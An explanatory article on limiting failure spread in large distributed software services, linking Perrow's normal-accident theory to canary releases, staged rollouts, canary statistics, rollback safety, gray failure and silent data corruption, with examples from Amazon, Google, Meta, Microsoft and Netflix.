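# Limiting the spread of failure in distributed software: staged rollouts, cells, bulkheads and rate limits

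## Tight coupling and how faults spread in software

Large online services, such as search engines, payment systems and video sites, are distributed systems, made up of programs on many computers that exchange messages over a network and look to the user like a single service. Some part of such a system is nearly always broken. In a typical year, thousands of machines and thousands of hard disks fail in a single Google cluster. The engineers who run these services therefore put much of their effort into keeping each fault small. They release new software to a few users before the rest, divide the service into separate copies, limit how much any one caller can use, and reject traffic that the machines can't handle.

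Much of the reasoning behind these habits appears in *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow asked why nuclear plants, chemical plants and ships have accidents that no one person's mistake can explain. His answer applies well, though not perfectly, to software.

### One request, step by step

A client is a program that sends a request, and a server is a program that answers it. Most programs in a large service do both, because answering one request means sending others. A dependency is anything a program needs to do its work. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) calls a dependency critical if its malfunction causes a malfunction in the service that relies on it.

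In its handbook on running large services, Google traces a request through an invented service that finds where a given word occurs in Shakespeare. The user's browser first gets the site's numerical address from DNS, the internet's directory of names. Google's DNS server consults a load balancer, a program that tracks how busy the machines in each region are, and returns the address of a suitable frontend. The browser connects to that frontend, which identifies the service the user wants, consults the load balancer again and passes the request to a Shakespeare server. This server consults the load balancer a third time to find a backend with spare capacity. The backend fetches the data from a database, and the answer returns through the same servers and reaches the user as a web page.

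This takes a few hundred milliseconds. The load balancer is in the path three times, and Google concedes that its failure "would wreak havoc".

Meanwhile, engineers keep changing the service. A deployment puts a new version of a program on the machines. Configuration is the set of values that programs read while they run, such as addresses, limits and routing rules, and a bad value can do as much damage as bad code. The control plane is the part of a system that makes and distributes changes, and the data plane is the part that serves users' requests. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that the terms come from network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane creates and distributes the routing rules.

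Control planes have more components than data planes, so they fail more often. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, physical servers keep local copies of the routing information they need. If the control plane fails, customers may be unable to start new virtual machines, but the ones already running stay connected. Amazon's *Static stability using Availability Zones* calls this property static stability.

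### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow developed his theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Four failures coincided there. The staff could easily have handled any one of them, but together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, traces such events to two properties of the system.

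A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers and operators did not foresee. It is tightly coupled when a disturbance in one part reaches others quickly, with little time, spare capacity or alternative to stop it. When a system has both properties, trouble is hard to understand and spreads before people can work out what is wrong. Perrow expects such a system to have a serious accident sooner or later, even if everyone does their job. He calls these accidents "normal" because they come with the design, although they may be very rare.

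Tight coupling and complexity can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and people can see what has gone wrong even when they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can fill in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

Software has a lot of interactive complexity. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a user's first request goes to a server running a new version of a program, and the response changes what the user's browser sends next. The second request goes to a server running the old version, which now behaves differently even though nobody has changed it. This can happen when nothing is broken. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow concentrated on failures that interact, but working parts can also interact in unsafe ways.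 Google's engineers now treat this as a practical problem, and Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) open a chapter on safety engineering in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* by asking what happens when a major outage occurs and no single component has failed.

### The marks of tight coupling, in software

Perrow gives a list of marks by which to recognise tight coupling, and each has a fairly exact counterpart in software.

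*No delay is possible.* The software counterpart is the synchronous call, in which one program sends a request to another and waits for the reply, while a user waits too. If the receiving program slows down, so does everything waiting on it. Treynor and colleagues advise making calls to non-critical dependencies asynchronous, so that the caller carries on without the reply. In *Can software learn from nuclear power?*, Ryan Barrett, a software engineer who read Perrow with cloud outages in mind, suggests replacing direct calls with queues, which hold requests until the receiver is ready for them. This makes the service more reliable but slower.

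*The steps have one fixed order.* The Shakespeare backend cannot answer before it has the data. But Google took the slowest job out of this sequence by having a separate program read the plays and build the index beforehand. If a rebuild runs a day late, people searching the old index won't notice.

*There is only one way to reach the goal.* In software, this means a service has a critical dependency and no fallback. A service has a second way if it can show slightly stale results from memory while its database is down.

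*There is little slack*, meaning spare time, capacity or choice that lets a system absorb a disturbance. For example, the Shakespeare service gets 3,470 queries a second at its peak and one copy of the backend can handle about 100, so it needs 35 copies. Google would run at least 37, so that the service can still handle peak load if one copy is down for an update when another's machine fails.

*Buffers exist only where someone designed them in.* In a loosely coupled system, substitutes often turn up by luck, such as a colleague who happens to be free to teach a class. This almost never happens in software. A second copy of a database exists only if somebody set it up and kept it current. Amazon spreads many of its services over three Availability Zones, groups of data centres that share no power supply, and buys 50 percent more capacity than the load requires. Each zone then runs at about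 two thirds of its tested limit, and any two can carry the full load. Amazon buys this capacity in advance, although starting new machines after a zone fails would be cheaper, because starting machines depends on the control plane, which is more likely to malfunction when the rest of the system is in trouble.

### The dilemma, and the way around it

A system that is both complex and tightly coupled is also hard to manage. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. But only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures, so complexity calls for local discretion. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for one organisation to provide both, and found that the managers of risky systems usually centralised too much. Barrett sees the same tendency in software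 operations, where it leaves complex failures unnoticed or misdiagnosed for hours.

The problem is worse in software because there is less time to respond. Treynor and colleagues allow five minutes for an engineer to start looking at an alert, and they warn that a service that waits for a person to switch traffic away from a fault has probably already missed its target. That leaves too little time for either a local expert or a central commander to help much. The response therefore has to be automatic, which is a strong form of central control because somebody decided in advance what to do, without seeing the particular case.

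Perrow saw no clear solution "beyond massive redesign and accompanying inefficiencies", and engineered decoupling is that redesign. If a fault cannot spread beyond one small part of the system, the rest keeps working and the people nearest the fault have time to think, so the organisation no longer needs central and local control at once. Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, recommended splitting systems into units joined by monitored links. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, argued that such modules loosen the coupling and make the complexity less interactive.

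Air traffic control is the standard example of decoupling. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them and keep aircraft far enough apart that a mistake can be corrected in time. Dulac and colleagues use it to argue that Perrow was too pessimistic. They say redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered, and agree with him that it adds complexity, but point out that decoupling and simplification need not. This is a fair criticism of Perrow's 1984 book, but it applies much less to his later work, where he used air traffic control as an example of decoupling himself. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much decoupling and simplification cost.

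Perrow (2011), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, acknowledges that an integrated design is often cheaper and faster to build than a modular one, with no complicated interfaces between modules and less duplication. He also cites evidence that coupling in software is a choice. Alan MacCormack and colleagues compared Mozilla's code before and after a major rewrite meant to reduce its complexity, and found the rewritten code more modular than a Linux system. The study measured how far a design change in one component affects others, which is related to but different from how far a failure spreads in a running service. Decoupling adds parts of its own, and protective devices can cause accidents too.

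### Three ways a fault spreads

**Faults can spread through a change.** A deployment or a new configuration value can put the same flaw on thousands of machines at once. Google reports that such changes trigger a majority of its incidents. Spare machines don't protect against this because they receive the same change. Perrow was once fairly unconcerned about flaws spreading this widely. Many computers mishandled the date at the start of 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. In 2011 he added that computers on the internet differ so much in their protective software and networks that one flaw could hardly reach them all.

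In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike affected more than 8 million Windows users and disrupted airlines, card payments and emergency telephone lines. The coupling was certainly tight, but it is debatable whether the outage was a normal accident in Perrow's sense, as Morris and colleagues call it. Perrow's definition requires two or more failures to interact unexpectedly, and he would call a bad update alone a component failure.

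Faults can spread through load, because when a component fails or slows down, its work moves to others. In Google's example of a Shakespeare search service, 16 copies of the backend serve Europe and Africa, which together send 1,400 queries a second at peak. If all 16 fail and the load balancer sends their traffic to other continents, the 27 copies there can handle about 2,700 queries a second, but worldwide demand is 3,470. Every remaining region is then overloaded, although nothing was wrong outside Europe, and each further copy that fails leaves more work for the rest.

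Cutting the link between regions would prevent this. Treynor and colleagues give the example of separating Australia from North America so that an overload in one cannot take down the other, but Australia then cannot borrow North America's spare capacity. In the Shakespeare example, Google keeps the link on purpose. It runs four copies in South America, where its own rule would require five, and lets the overflow go to other continents. This saves a fifth of the hardware in South America, but an overload there can still spread through the same link.

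Two services that never exchange a message can still fail together if both rely on the same database, network or load balancer. Engineers call this common-mode failure, and it makes availability estimates that assume independence too optimistic. For example, if one copy of some data is available 99.9 percent of the time, three independent copies should all be unavailable at once only one billionth of the time. Treynor and colleagues present this calculation but reject its result because real failures are never fully independent. Distance does not guarantee independence, and two different systems near each other may be safer than the same system in two distant places.

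### Blast radius and the arithmetic of harm

The blast radius of a fault is the largest share of users or functions that it can harm. It is one of the three factors in a simple formula:

expected harm = probability of the fault × share of users affected × duration

A faulty change that is live for 30 minutes causes 30 minutes of full outage if it reaches everyone, but the equivalent of only 0.3 minutes if it reaches 1 percent of users. A service with a 99.99 percent availability target can be down for about 53 minutes a year, so the full release uses more than half of that allowance and the 1 percent release uses less than a hundredth. At 1 percent exposure, the fault would have to go unnoticed for 50 hours to do as much harm as a 30-minute full outage.

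Treynor and colleagues work through a whole year this way. Their example service has five critical dependencies, each available 99.999 percent of the time, which together use up 26 of the 53 minutes. That leaves 27 minutes for the service's own faults. They expect four of these. One hits everybody, and the other three each stay within one of the service's five separate sections and so hit 20 percent of users. Together the four equal 1.6 full outages, which leaves 17 minutes to deal with each fault. Detection takes two of those minutes and getting an engineer started takes five, so ten remain for the repair. If all four faults hit everybody, there would be less than seven minutes for each, and that time would run out before the engineer had started. Limiting how many users a fault reaches therefore gives engineers back some of the response time that tight coupling takes away.

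The share of users harmed can be much larger than the share of machines at fault. In an example from Amazon, one of three zones has a fault that the load balancer cannot detect. If a request passes through two services, each spread over all three zones, its chance of avoiding the bad zone is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so a fault in a third of the system affects more than half of the requests. With five such services in a row, about 13 percent of requests avoid the bad zone. If every call stays inside the zone where it began, two thirds of requests avoid it, however many services they pass through. Amazon builds some of its basic network services this way, accepting the extra complexity of running a separate service in each zone.

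The formula gives the same figure for a half-hour outage that affects everyone and a 50-hour outage that affects 1 percent of users, although the longer outage is worse for each user it affects. It also assumes that harm ends when the fault does. That is true of a page that fails to load but not of a leak of private data, which Google explicitly excludes from its version of the calculation.

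## Canary and staged releases

In a staged rollout, engineers release a change to successively larger groups of machines or users and check the results between stages, so that a bad change doesn't reach everyone at once. The small first group is called the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. Google calculates that if a new version fails 20 percent of its requests and the canary gets 5 percent of the traffic, the faulty version fails only 1 percent of all requests. The wait between stages is slack in Perrow's sense, and every team has to decide how long it should be.

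### From source code to the first machine

Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer, wrote a detailed account of the company's releases in 2020. Amazon published it, and AWS (2021) reprinted it in comments to NIST, the US standards agency. Software runs almost all of the release steps, in a sequence called a pipeline, usually without anyone watching.

At the start, another member of the team reads and approves every change, and nobody checks it by hand again before customers receive it. Some teams use a checklist that covers whether existing alarms would detect trouble and whether the team could undo the change in production. The pipeline then compiles the code, tests small pieces of it against simulated dependencies, and packages and signs the result.

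The package next passes through test environments that customers never see. In the first two, automated tests call the service the way a customer would. The last, called gamma, is as close to production as Amazon can make it, with the same alarms and the same release procedure. The pipeline puts the new version on a single gamma machine for 30 minutes or an hour and leaves the old version on the others. The two versions will have to work side by side in production, and this test can reveal that one writes data the other can't read before the problem affects customers.

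Production also starts with a single machine, the canary, in what Amazon calls the one-box stage. The canary typically gets at most 10 percent of the requests in its zone or region (a region is a group of Availability Zones in one part of the world). If Amazon's 76 zones in 2020 had all carried equal traffic, a canary taking 10 percent of one zone's requests would have handled about 0.13 percent of the total. A fault there would barely change the service's overall error rate, so the one-box stage has separate alarms that count only the requests the canary served. The pipeline waits at least an hour before continuing.

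### Waves, bake time and automatic rollback

The rest of the fleet receives the new version in batches, typically of no more than 33 percent of a region's machines. Amazon can take that many out of service because it already runs enough capacity to lose a whole zone. Some teams replace only 5 percent at a time, but if something goes wrong they restore the old version 33 percent at a time.

The pipeline releases to regions in waves. The first wave is one region with few requests, and the second is one with many, where customers will probably use all of the new code. In Liguori's example, the third wave covers three regions, the fourth up to 12, and the fifth the rest. Within each region, the pipeline changes only one zone (or one cell, a complete copy of the service for a fixed share of users) at a time, even in the late waves. Brooker (2022) explains this caution in *Software Deployment,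 Speed, and Safety*. Releases are one of the main causes of common-mode failure, because a single release can take down machines that were meant to back each other up.

Bake time is the wait at one stage before a change moves to the next. AWS sets a minimum of 12 hours for the first wave and two to four hours for each later one. Early waves get the longest waits because the team knows least about the change then. On this schedule, a typical change reaches every region in four or five business days, whereas releasing to one zone at a time could take weeks.

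Hours are an imperfect measure because software mostly fails while it is doing work, and a new version that nobody uses overnight has not been tested. Brooker considers counting requests instead, but the mix of requests changes with the time of day and the season, and someone would have to know in advance which ones matter. Amazon uses both measures, so a pipeline may have to wait for a set time and also for, say, 100 requests to a particular function.

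Throughout this time, an alarm can reverse the release without anyone's approval. It goes off when errors, response times, or processor, memory or disk use cross set limits. It also calls an engineer, who often finds the rollback already under way. Because a change to one program can break another, each team combines the alarms of all its services. If any goes off, the pipeline reverses every release the team has in progress in that region. This also reverses harmless releases, because the pipeline doesn't wait for a diagnosis. Someone may still have to make repairs by hand afterwards, so Amazon's pipelines don't start releases at night or on weekends, and many teams also exclude Fridays.

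Microsoft is known for deployment rings, a variant that groups users rather than locations. The innermost ring is the company's own staff, the next is customers who have volunteered for early versions, and the outer rings hold everyone else. Volunteers tolerate more problems and report more of them, but they are less representative of later users, whereas Amazon's second wave is meant to be representative.

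Slow releases loosen coupling, but they cause delay and add interactive complexity, which grows with the number of versions running side by side. Amazon, for example, lets a new set of changes enter production as soon as the previous set has moved on a step, so several versions of a service are live in different places for days.

### What to compare the canary with

Fixed limits catch gross failures but are much worse at catching a small rise in errors or delays, because both also rise and fall with traffic. A limit loose enough for the busiest hour will miss a fault in a quiet one. The usual remedy is to compare the new version with a control group that keeps the old version and handles the same kind of traffic at the same time, so that daily and weekly swings affect both groups and cancel out. *FIRE* (2026) lists systems at Google, Netflix, Microsoft and Meta that evaluate releases this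 way. At Meta, every change to code or configuration has to pass such a system. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison with a control works better than fixed limits for slow or traffic-dependent faults.

Comparing the service before and after a change can mislead, because time is itself one of the biggest causes of change in any metric. A team that releases on Monday, for example, would be comparing a working day with a weekend. This method also requires replacing the whole old system first, so a broken release affects every user until someone reverses it. Google points out this weakness in the usual form of blue/green deployment, where a team keeps two complete copies of the system, updates the idle one and then switches all traffic to it.

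Machines already running the old version make a poor control for a canary. They have been up for days and their caches are full, so a program that started a minute ago will look slow beside them even if its code is no slower. It will also use less memory, which could hide a leak. Teams that use Kayenta, a tool Google and Netflix developed together, therefore start a new baseline group alongside the canary. According to Kaul and Phillips in *Introducing Kayenta*, the baseline runs the old version, and each group typically has three machines. The rest of production stays unchanged and is not part of the comparison.

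In a small service, this arrangement can send too much traffic to the canary. If a service runs on two machines and the team adds one canary and one baseline, the canary gets a quarter of the traffic. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, describes how CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, solved this by having its load balancer send each group a chosen share of requests, regardless of how many machines the group has.

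The control group also needs to be separate from the canary, but it is never fully separate. Both usually share databases and networks, so a canary that overloads a database also slows the control, and the comparison shows no difference. In some CloudKitchens outages, the canary looked healthier than the baseline because it had introduced a data format that only the new version could process, so the errors appeared in the old version. Google therefore recommends checking metrics against absolute limits as well as against the control.

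### Which metrics count

Google advises ranking metrics by how well they reflect problems that users would notice, and using perhaps a dozen at most. For a web service, the best two are usually the share of requests that fail and the time taken to answer. Google is wary of processor use, which can rise without hurting anybody. Others are less strict; Meta's default checks, for example, include processor and memory use.

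Even failed requests need interpretation. A "not found" code may mean that a server has wrongly stopped serving a page, or that somebody posted a mistyped link on a popular forum. Google therefore leaves such codes out of the comparison and has a separate program keep requesting a page that should exist. The period a metric covers also matters. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and the metric is errors per hour, half of the errors may date from before the canary started.

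A team releasing in several stages doesn't have to use every metric from the start. Crashes and failed requests show up clearly in a tiny canary, and subtler measures can wait for a larger one. At Meta, the owner of a check can have it skipped on the smallest canaries, which produce too little data for a meaningful result.

### Two ways to reach a verdict

Google's Canary Analysis Service (CAS) evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) explains that CAS only observes, while a separate rollout tool installs the change, sends CAS a list of the canary and control machines, and acts on the result. For each metric, CAS fetches measurements from both groups and applies a statistical test. The canary fails overall if it fails any of these tests. CAS returns PASS, FAIL, or NONE if it could not reach a verdict. It deliberately gives no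 confidence score, because each rollout tool would then need its own rule for using the score.

If one failed test is enough to stop a release, noise will stop many good releases. CAS reduces these false alarms by keeping a record of past releases and ignoring a failure if the same metric has often failed the same test during similar releases. As a result, if an engineer keeps retrying a dangerous release, CAS will eventually accept it as normal. CAS also makes only relative comparisons, which are misleading when a value is usually close to zero, because a handful of errors then looks like a huge increase. Some Google engineers have also ignored a correct FAIL and released a broken version, which Davidovič and Beyer attribute to mistrust of complicated automation.

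Kayenta, which plugs into the open-source release tool Spinnaker, calculates a score instead. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the method. For each metric, Kayenta applies the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the measurements from both groups together and tests whether one group's tend to be higher. It marks the canary "High" or "Low" on that metric only if the 98 percent confidence interval for the difference lies wholly outside a band around zero and the change is bigger than the team allows. Each metric group's score is the percentage of its metrics that pass, and the final score is a weighted average of the group scores.

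Suppose errors have a weight of 60 and both error metrics pass, while response times have a weight of 40 and four of their five metrics pass. The score is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests failing a canary at once if any run scores below 75, and requiring at least 95 on the last run. A canary that scores 92 could therefore continue after an earlier run, but would fail if that were its last. Teams can also send middling scores to a person for approval. If they mark a metric as critical, a large enough change in it sets the whole score to zero.

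Averaging reduces the effect of noise, but it can also hide a real fault. If one metric in a group of 20 fails, the group scores 95 and passes. Spinnaker therefore advises teams to keep groups small and to mark error rates as critical. A canary can also pass because the data are too noisy. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23 percent, above the team's limit of 20 percent, but the canary passes because the measurements vary too much to establish that the rise is real.

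### How much traffic a verdict needs

Whether a canary can detect a given fault is largely a matter of arithmetic. Let p₁ be the normal share of requests that fail and p₂ the share under the faulty version. A standard approximation for the number of requests that each group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, a 5 percent chance of an alarm when the two versions are equally good. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of an alarm when the fault is real. For a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, n is about 23,500. If the service gets 1,000 requests a second, a 1 percent canary gets 10 a second and needs about 39 minutes to reach n. The test will still miss one such fault in five. A second test of the same size at the next stage would raise the chance of catching such a fault to 96 percent, but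 it would also raise the chance of a false alarm to nearly 10 percent.

The difference between the two rates enters as a square, so small faults are far more expensive to detect than large ones. For the same service:

| Failure rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests per group | Time with a 1% canary | Time with a 10% canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,100 | 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 0.2% | about 23,500 | 39 minutes | 4 minutes |
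| 0.15% | about 78,000 | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 0.11% | about 1.6 million | 46 hours | 4.6 hours |

These times assume a control group the same size as the canary. Using all the remaining traffic as the control would cut the 39 minutes to about 26, so a small fresh baseline makes the test longer as well as requiring extra machines.

A 10 percent canary detects a fault ten times faster than a 1 percent canary, so roughly the same number of requests hit the fault before it is detected. The main reason to use a small canary is to limit the damage from severe faults. Suppose the new version fails every request and CAS takes five minutes to reach a verdict, because it needs at least about five minutes of data. The 1 percent canary then loses 3,000 requests and the 10 percent canary loses 30,000. Some faults, such as a slow memory leak, take hours to appear regardless of traffic, so a longer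 canary is better for those.

All of this assumes that requests fail independently, and they often don't. One broken phone may retry the same request many times, and one bad machine may fail everything sent to it. If failures always came in blocks of ten, the canary would need about ten times as many requests, and 39 minutes would become six and a half hours. If the canary runs on a single machine, even 23,500 requests can't separate a fault in the new version from a fault in the hardware.

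When a canary has no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its true failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of n requests in a row succeeding is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so after n requests without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n. Three thousand requests without a failure bound it at about 0.1 percent. Amazon's example of waiting for 100 requests to one function bounds that function's failure rate at only about 3 percent, which would catch a plainly broken function but not much else. For a function that appears in one request out of a thousand, a bound of 0.1 percent takes about 3 million requests in all, or 83 hours on the 1 percent canary. A busy region reaches that count sooner, which helps explain why Amazon's second region is a busy one.

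More metrics catch more kinds of fault, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent metrics, each tested at the 5 percent significance level, the chance that at least one fails on a good release is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Real metrics tend to move together, which lowers the figure. A team can bring the overall chance back to about 5 percent by testing each metric at 5/12 of a percent, but the canary then needs about 41,000 requests instead of 23,500, and 69 minutes instead of 39.

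Testing a canary repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, just as adding metrics does. Engineers at Netflix wanted to stop bad releases early, so they ran Kayenta's test several times during one canary, although the test is valid only if run once. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent, the Mann–Whitney test gave a false alarm in 57 of the 100 canaries and another common test did so in 64.

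Their replacement, a sequential test, gave none. It draws a confidence band around the distribution of each group's measurements, wide enough to hold at every sample size at once, and raises the alarm when the bands separate. In two real canaries at Netflix, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing and 65 seconds to detect a slower start to playback. The older method would have taken at least half an hour. Lindon and colleagues' formulas make the band at 5,000 observations about twice as wide as one meant for a single look, so the same precision takes roughly four times the data. That is practical at Netflix's volume but may not be for a small service. They also let a canary pass only when the data show that any remaining difference is smaller than a tolerance the team has chosen, so a release can't pass just because its measurements were noisy.

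False alarms from health checks cause delays, but they do more harm by making engineers stop trusting the checks. KL and colleagues found this to be the main drawback of health checks at Meta. The company began measuring how often each check was wrong, let engineers test new limits on 30 days of past data, and improved the default checks that most teams never change. Within a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1 to 2.7 percent.

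### When rollback does not work

The methods described so far rely on being able to roll back a release. Rollback restores the old program but leaves behind the data that the new version has written. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new version that starts compressing the files it saves to disk, which the old version can't read. If the machines share storage, those still running the old version fail when they read these files during the release, before any rollback.

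Changing a single number can make two versions of a program incompatible. Suppose two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and each closes the connection if the signal is late. If a new version sends the signal every ten seconds, the new servers will work with each other, but old servers will disconnect from them during both rollout and rollback.

Amazon splits such a change into two releases. When a service is moving its stored data from the XML format to JSON, for example, the first release lets every server read both formats while they all keep writing XML. The second makes them write JSON. The team can safely reverse either release by itself, because at each point every server can read whatever the others write. The method works only if the first release has reached every server, and many deployment tools report success when most have it,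 so Amazon checks them all. It also waits, usually for a few days, between the two releases. Once the second release has written JSON, the team can no longer go back to the version from before the first. The service must also remain able to read XML until someone has rewritten every old record.

Since these problems are hard to see in the code, AWS tests for them directly. Engineers install the new version on half of a test fleet, then on all of it, and then roll it back in the same steps, with realistic traffic running throughout. AWS learned that the test fleet has to run the old and new versions together. One fleet had a single server per service, and another updated all its servers at once to save time, so the tests missed faults that then appeared in production.

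Two releases and a careful test solve the problem of formats, but they can't restore data that a faulty version has corrupted or deleted, or undo its disclosure to the wrong person. Brooker adds that even services without a database hold state that can be damaged this way, in queued requests and half-finished jobs. A 1 percent canary still limits how many customers lose data, but for those customers a fast rollback only stops further damage. Brooker concludes that systems that store data need a higher standard of testing before the first machine gets the change.

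## Faults that staged releases do not detect

A canary catches a fault only if the fault does measurable harm to a small group of machines, within the bake time and under that day's traffic. Many serious faults do not meet all of these conditions, so they reach the whole fleet.

Some harm doesn't appear in ordinary canary metrics. On 17 February 2025, Microsoft introduced a code defect that kept some records of user logins out of Defender for Cloud Apps, which security teams use to investigate suspicious activity. The company deployed a fix on 30 November, more than nine months later, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026). The records still existed in another Microsoft tool, but Defender's searches and alerts ran without them. A missing record doesn't cause an error message or a slow response, so the metrics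 would have looked normal. A new version of an AI model can also pass if it answers every request on time but answers some of them worse than the old version did.

Other faults are too rare to show up in the canary. Suppose a new version fails only on the one machine in a thousand that has a particular disk controller. A canary of 100 randomly chosen machines has a 9.5 percent chance of including at least one such machine, and a 95 percent chance would require about 3,000 machines. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, therefore has an early release stage with a deliberate mix of hardware, firmware and workloads.

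Some faults cause harm only after the bake time has ended. The usual example is a memory leak, in which a program keeps allocating memory without releasing it. If the program leaks 100 megabytes a day on a machine with 4 gigabytes free, the machine runs out of memory after about 40 days.

The hardest faults to catch appear only at full load or in an unusual combination of conditions. A canary server normally gets as much traffic as the other servers, so a good result shows only that the new release works under ordinary conditions.

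### Gray failure

A gray failure is a fault that affects users while the system's own health checks report no problem. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) argued that such faults cause most major breakdowns in cloud systems. A cloud has plenty of spare parts, but they help only if something detects that a part has failed. Fail-stop behaviour, where a machine stops completely, is much easier to detect than a partial failure.

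Huang and colleagues trace the difficulty to differential observability, which means that different observers of the same system reach different conclusions about whether it is working. There are four possible combinations:

| | Health checks find no problem | Health checks find a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice no problem | Healthy system, or a latent defect | The system is tolerating a fault |
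| Users notice a problem | Gray failure | Crash |

In a talk also called *Gray Failure*, Huang and Li (2024) describe a case from a distributed storage service. One server had almost no free space, but the program managing the servers still listed it as healthy and kept sending it data. The server crashed, restarted, looked healthy again and received more data. When the program finally removed it, the other servers had to make new copies of everything it had held, which used up their own free space.

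Their second case involves ZooKeeper, a program that other distributed systems use for coordination. One ZooKeeper server acts as leader and the rest follow it. A network problem left one of the leader's threads stuck while sending data and holding a lock that other operations needed. (A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program, and a lock stops two threads from changing the same data at once.) Requests to write data hung, but a separate thread kept sending the followers signals that the leader was alive, so they never elected a new one. The leader also replied correctly to ZooKeeper's built-in health query.

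Azure's release checks used a separate watchdog for each cluster of machines, which stopped a rollout if more than a set number of machines in that cluster failed. If the limit were five and an update broke four machines in each of 500 clusters, 2,000 machines would fail without stopping the rollout. When several rollouts ran at once, the watchdog could also attribute a failure to the wrong one.

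Microsoft added a central system called Gandalf, which compares all failures with all updates across the fleet. Each update reaches the clusters at different times over a period of weeks. If a fault appears in one cluster after another, each time soon after the update arrives, the update probably caused it. Gandalf gives more weight to recent updates than to old ones, which is sensible in most cases but makes it less useful against a defect that stays dormant for months.

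### When redundancy makes things worse

Redundancy works well against parts that stop completely, because independent copies are rarely all down at once. Gray failure can reverse this. If a request has to pass through n components and each is half-broken with probability p, the chance that it meets at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This grows with n. When p is 0.1 percent, it is about 1 percent for 10 components, 9.5 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000.

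Huang and colleagues apply this to the switches at the core of a data centre's network. A search engine splits each query among many servers and waits for nearly all of them to answer, and each message crosses a core switch chosen more or less at random. The network routes traffic around a switch that fails completely, but keeps sending traffic through one that silently drops some of its packets. With 10 switches and 50 messages, the chance that at least one message crosses a single bad switch is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent, so that switch can delay nearly every query.

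Adding switches doesn't help much. With 20 switches, the chance of crossing a particular bad one is still 92 percent. A bad switch is also more likely to be present. If each is half-broken 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one is bad rises from 9.6 percent with 10 switches to 18 percent with 20.

The argument assumes that each request needs many components. If a request goes to just one of n copies, its chance of reaching a bad one is p regardless of n, and a failed request can be retried on another copy. The argument is therefore against long chains and wide fan-outs (requests that one server splits among many) more than against spare copies.

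### Processors that calculate wrongly

In silent data corruption, an extreme case of gray failure, a computer produces or stores wrong data without reporting an error. In 2021, Google and Meta both reported that a small number of the processors in their fleets had passed their factory tests but calculated incorrectly without visibly failing. Engineers had long assumed that a processor that passed these tests would either calculate correctly or visibly fail.

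*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., Google, 2021) describes a data-analysis system that began to give wrong answers after a harmless-looking change to a software library. The new code was correct, but it made heavier use of some rarely used instructions, which a few machines carried out wrongly. Usually only one core, one of the many processing units on a chip, was faulty. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines. Rolling back the library would have stopped the errors but left the faulty cores in service.

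*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021) describes how Meta traced missing database records to one processor core. A program calculated each file's decompressed size before unpacking it. Part of the calculation was 1.1⁵³, which is about 156, but this core returned zero, so the program treated the files as empty and skipped them. Meta then tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors.

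Later measurements suggest a similar order of magnitude. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, found faults in 3.61 of every 10,000 processors in a sample of more than a million at Alibaba. At that rate, a canary of 100 processors has about a 3.5 percent chance of including a faulty one. Silent data corruption also affects graphics processors. Meta attributed six of the 419 unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 graphics processors.

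Crash and error counts don't reveal a bad processor core because the program usually finishes normally and passes on a wrong result. Memory has built-in codes that detect altered data, but they can't detect a result that was already wrong when it reached memory. When a bad core does cause a crash, the crash looks like a software bug. Comparing the canary with a control group doesn't help much either, since a bad core is as likely to be in one as in the other.

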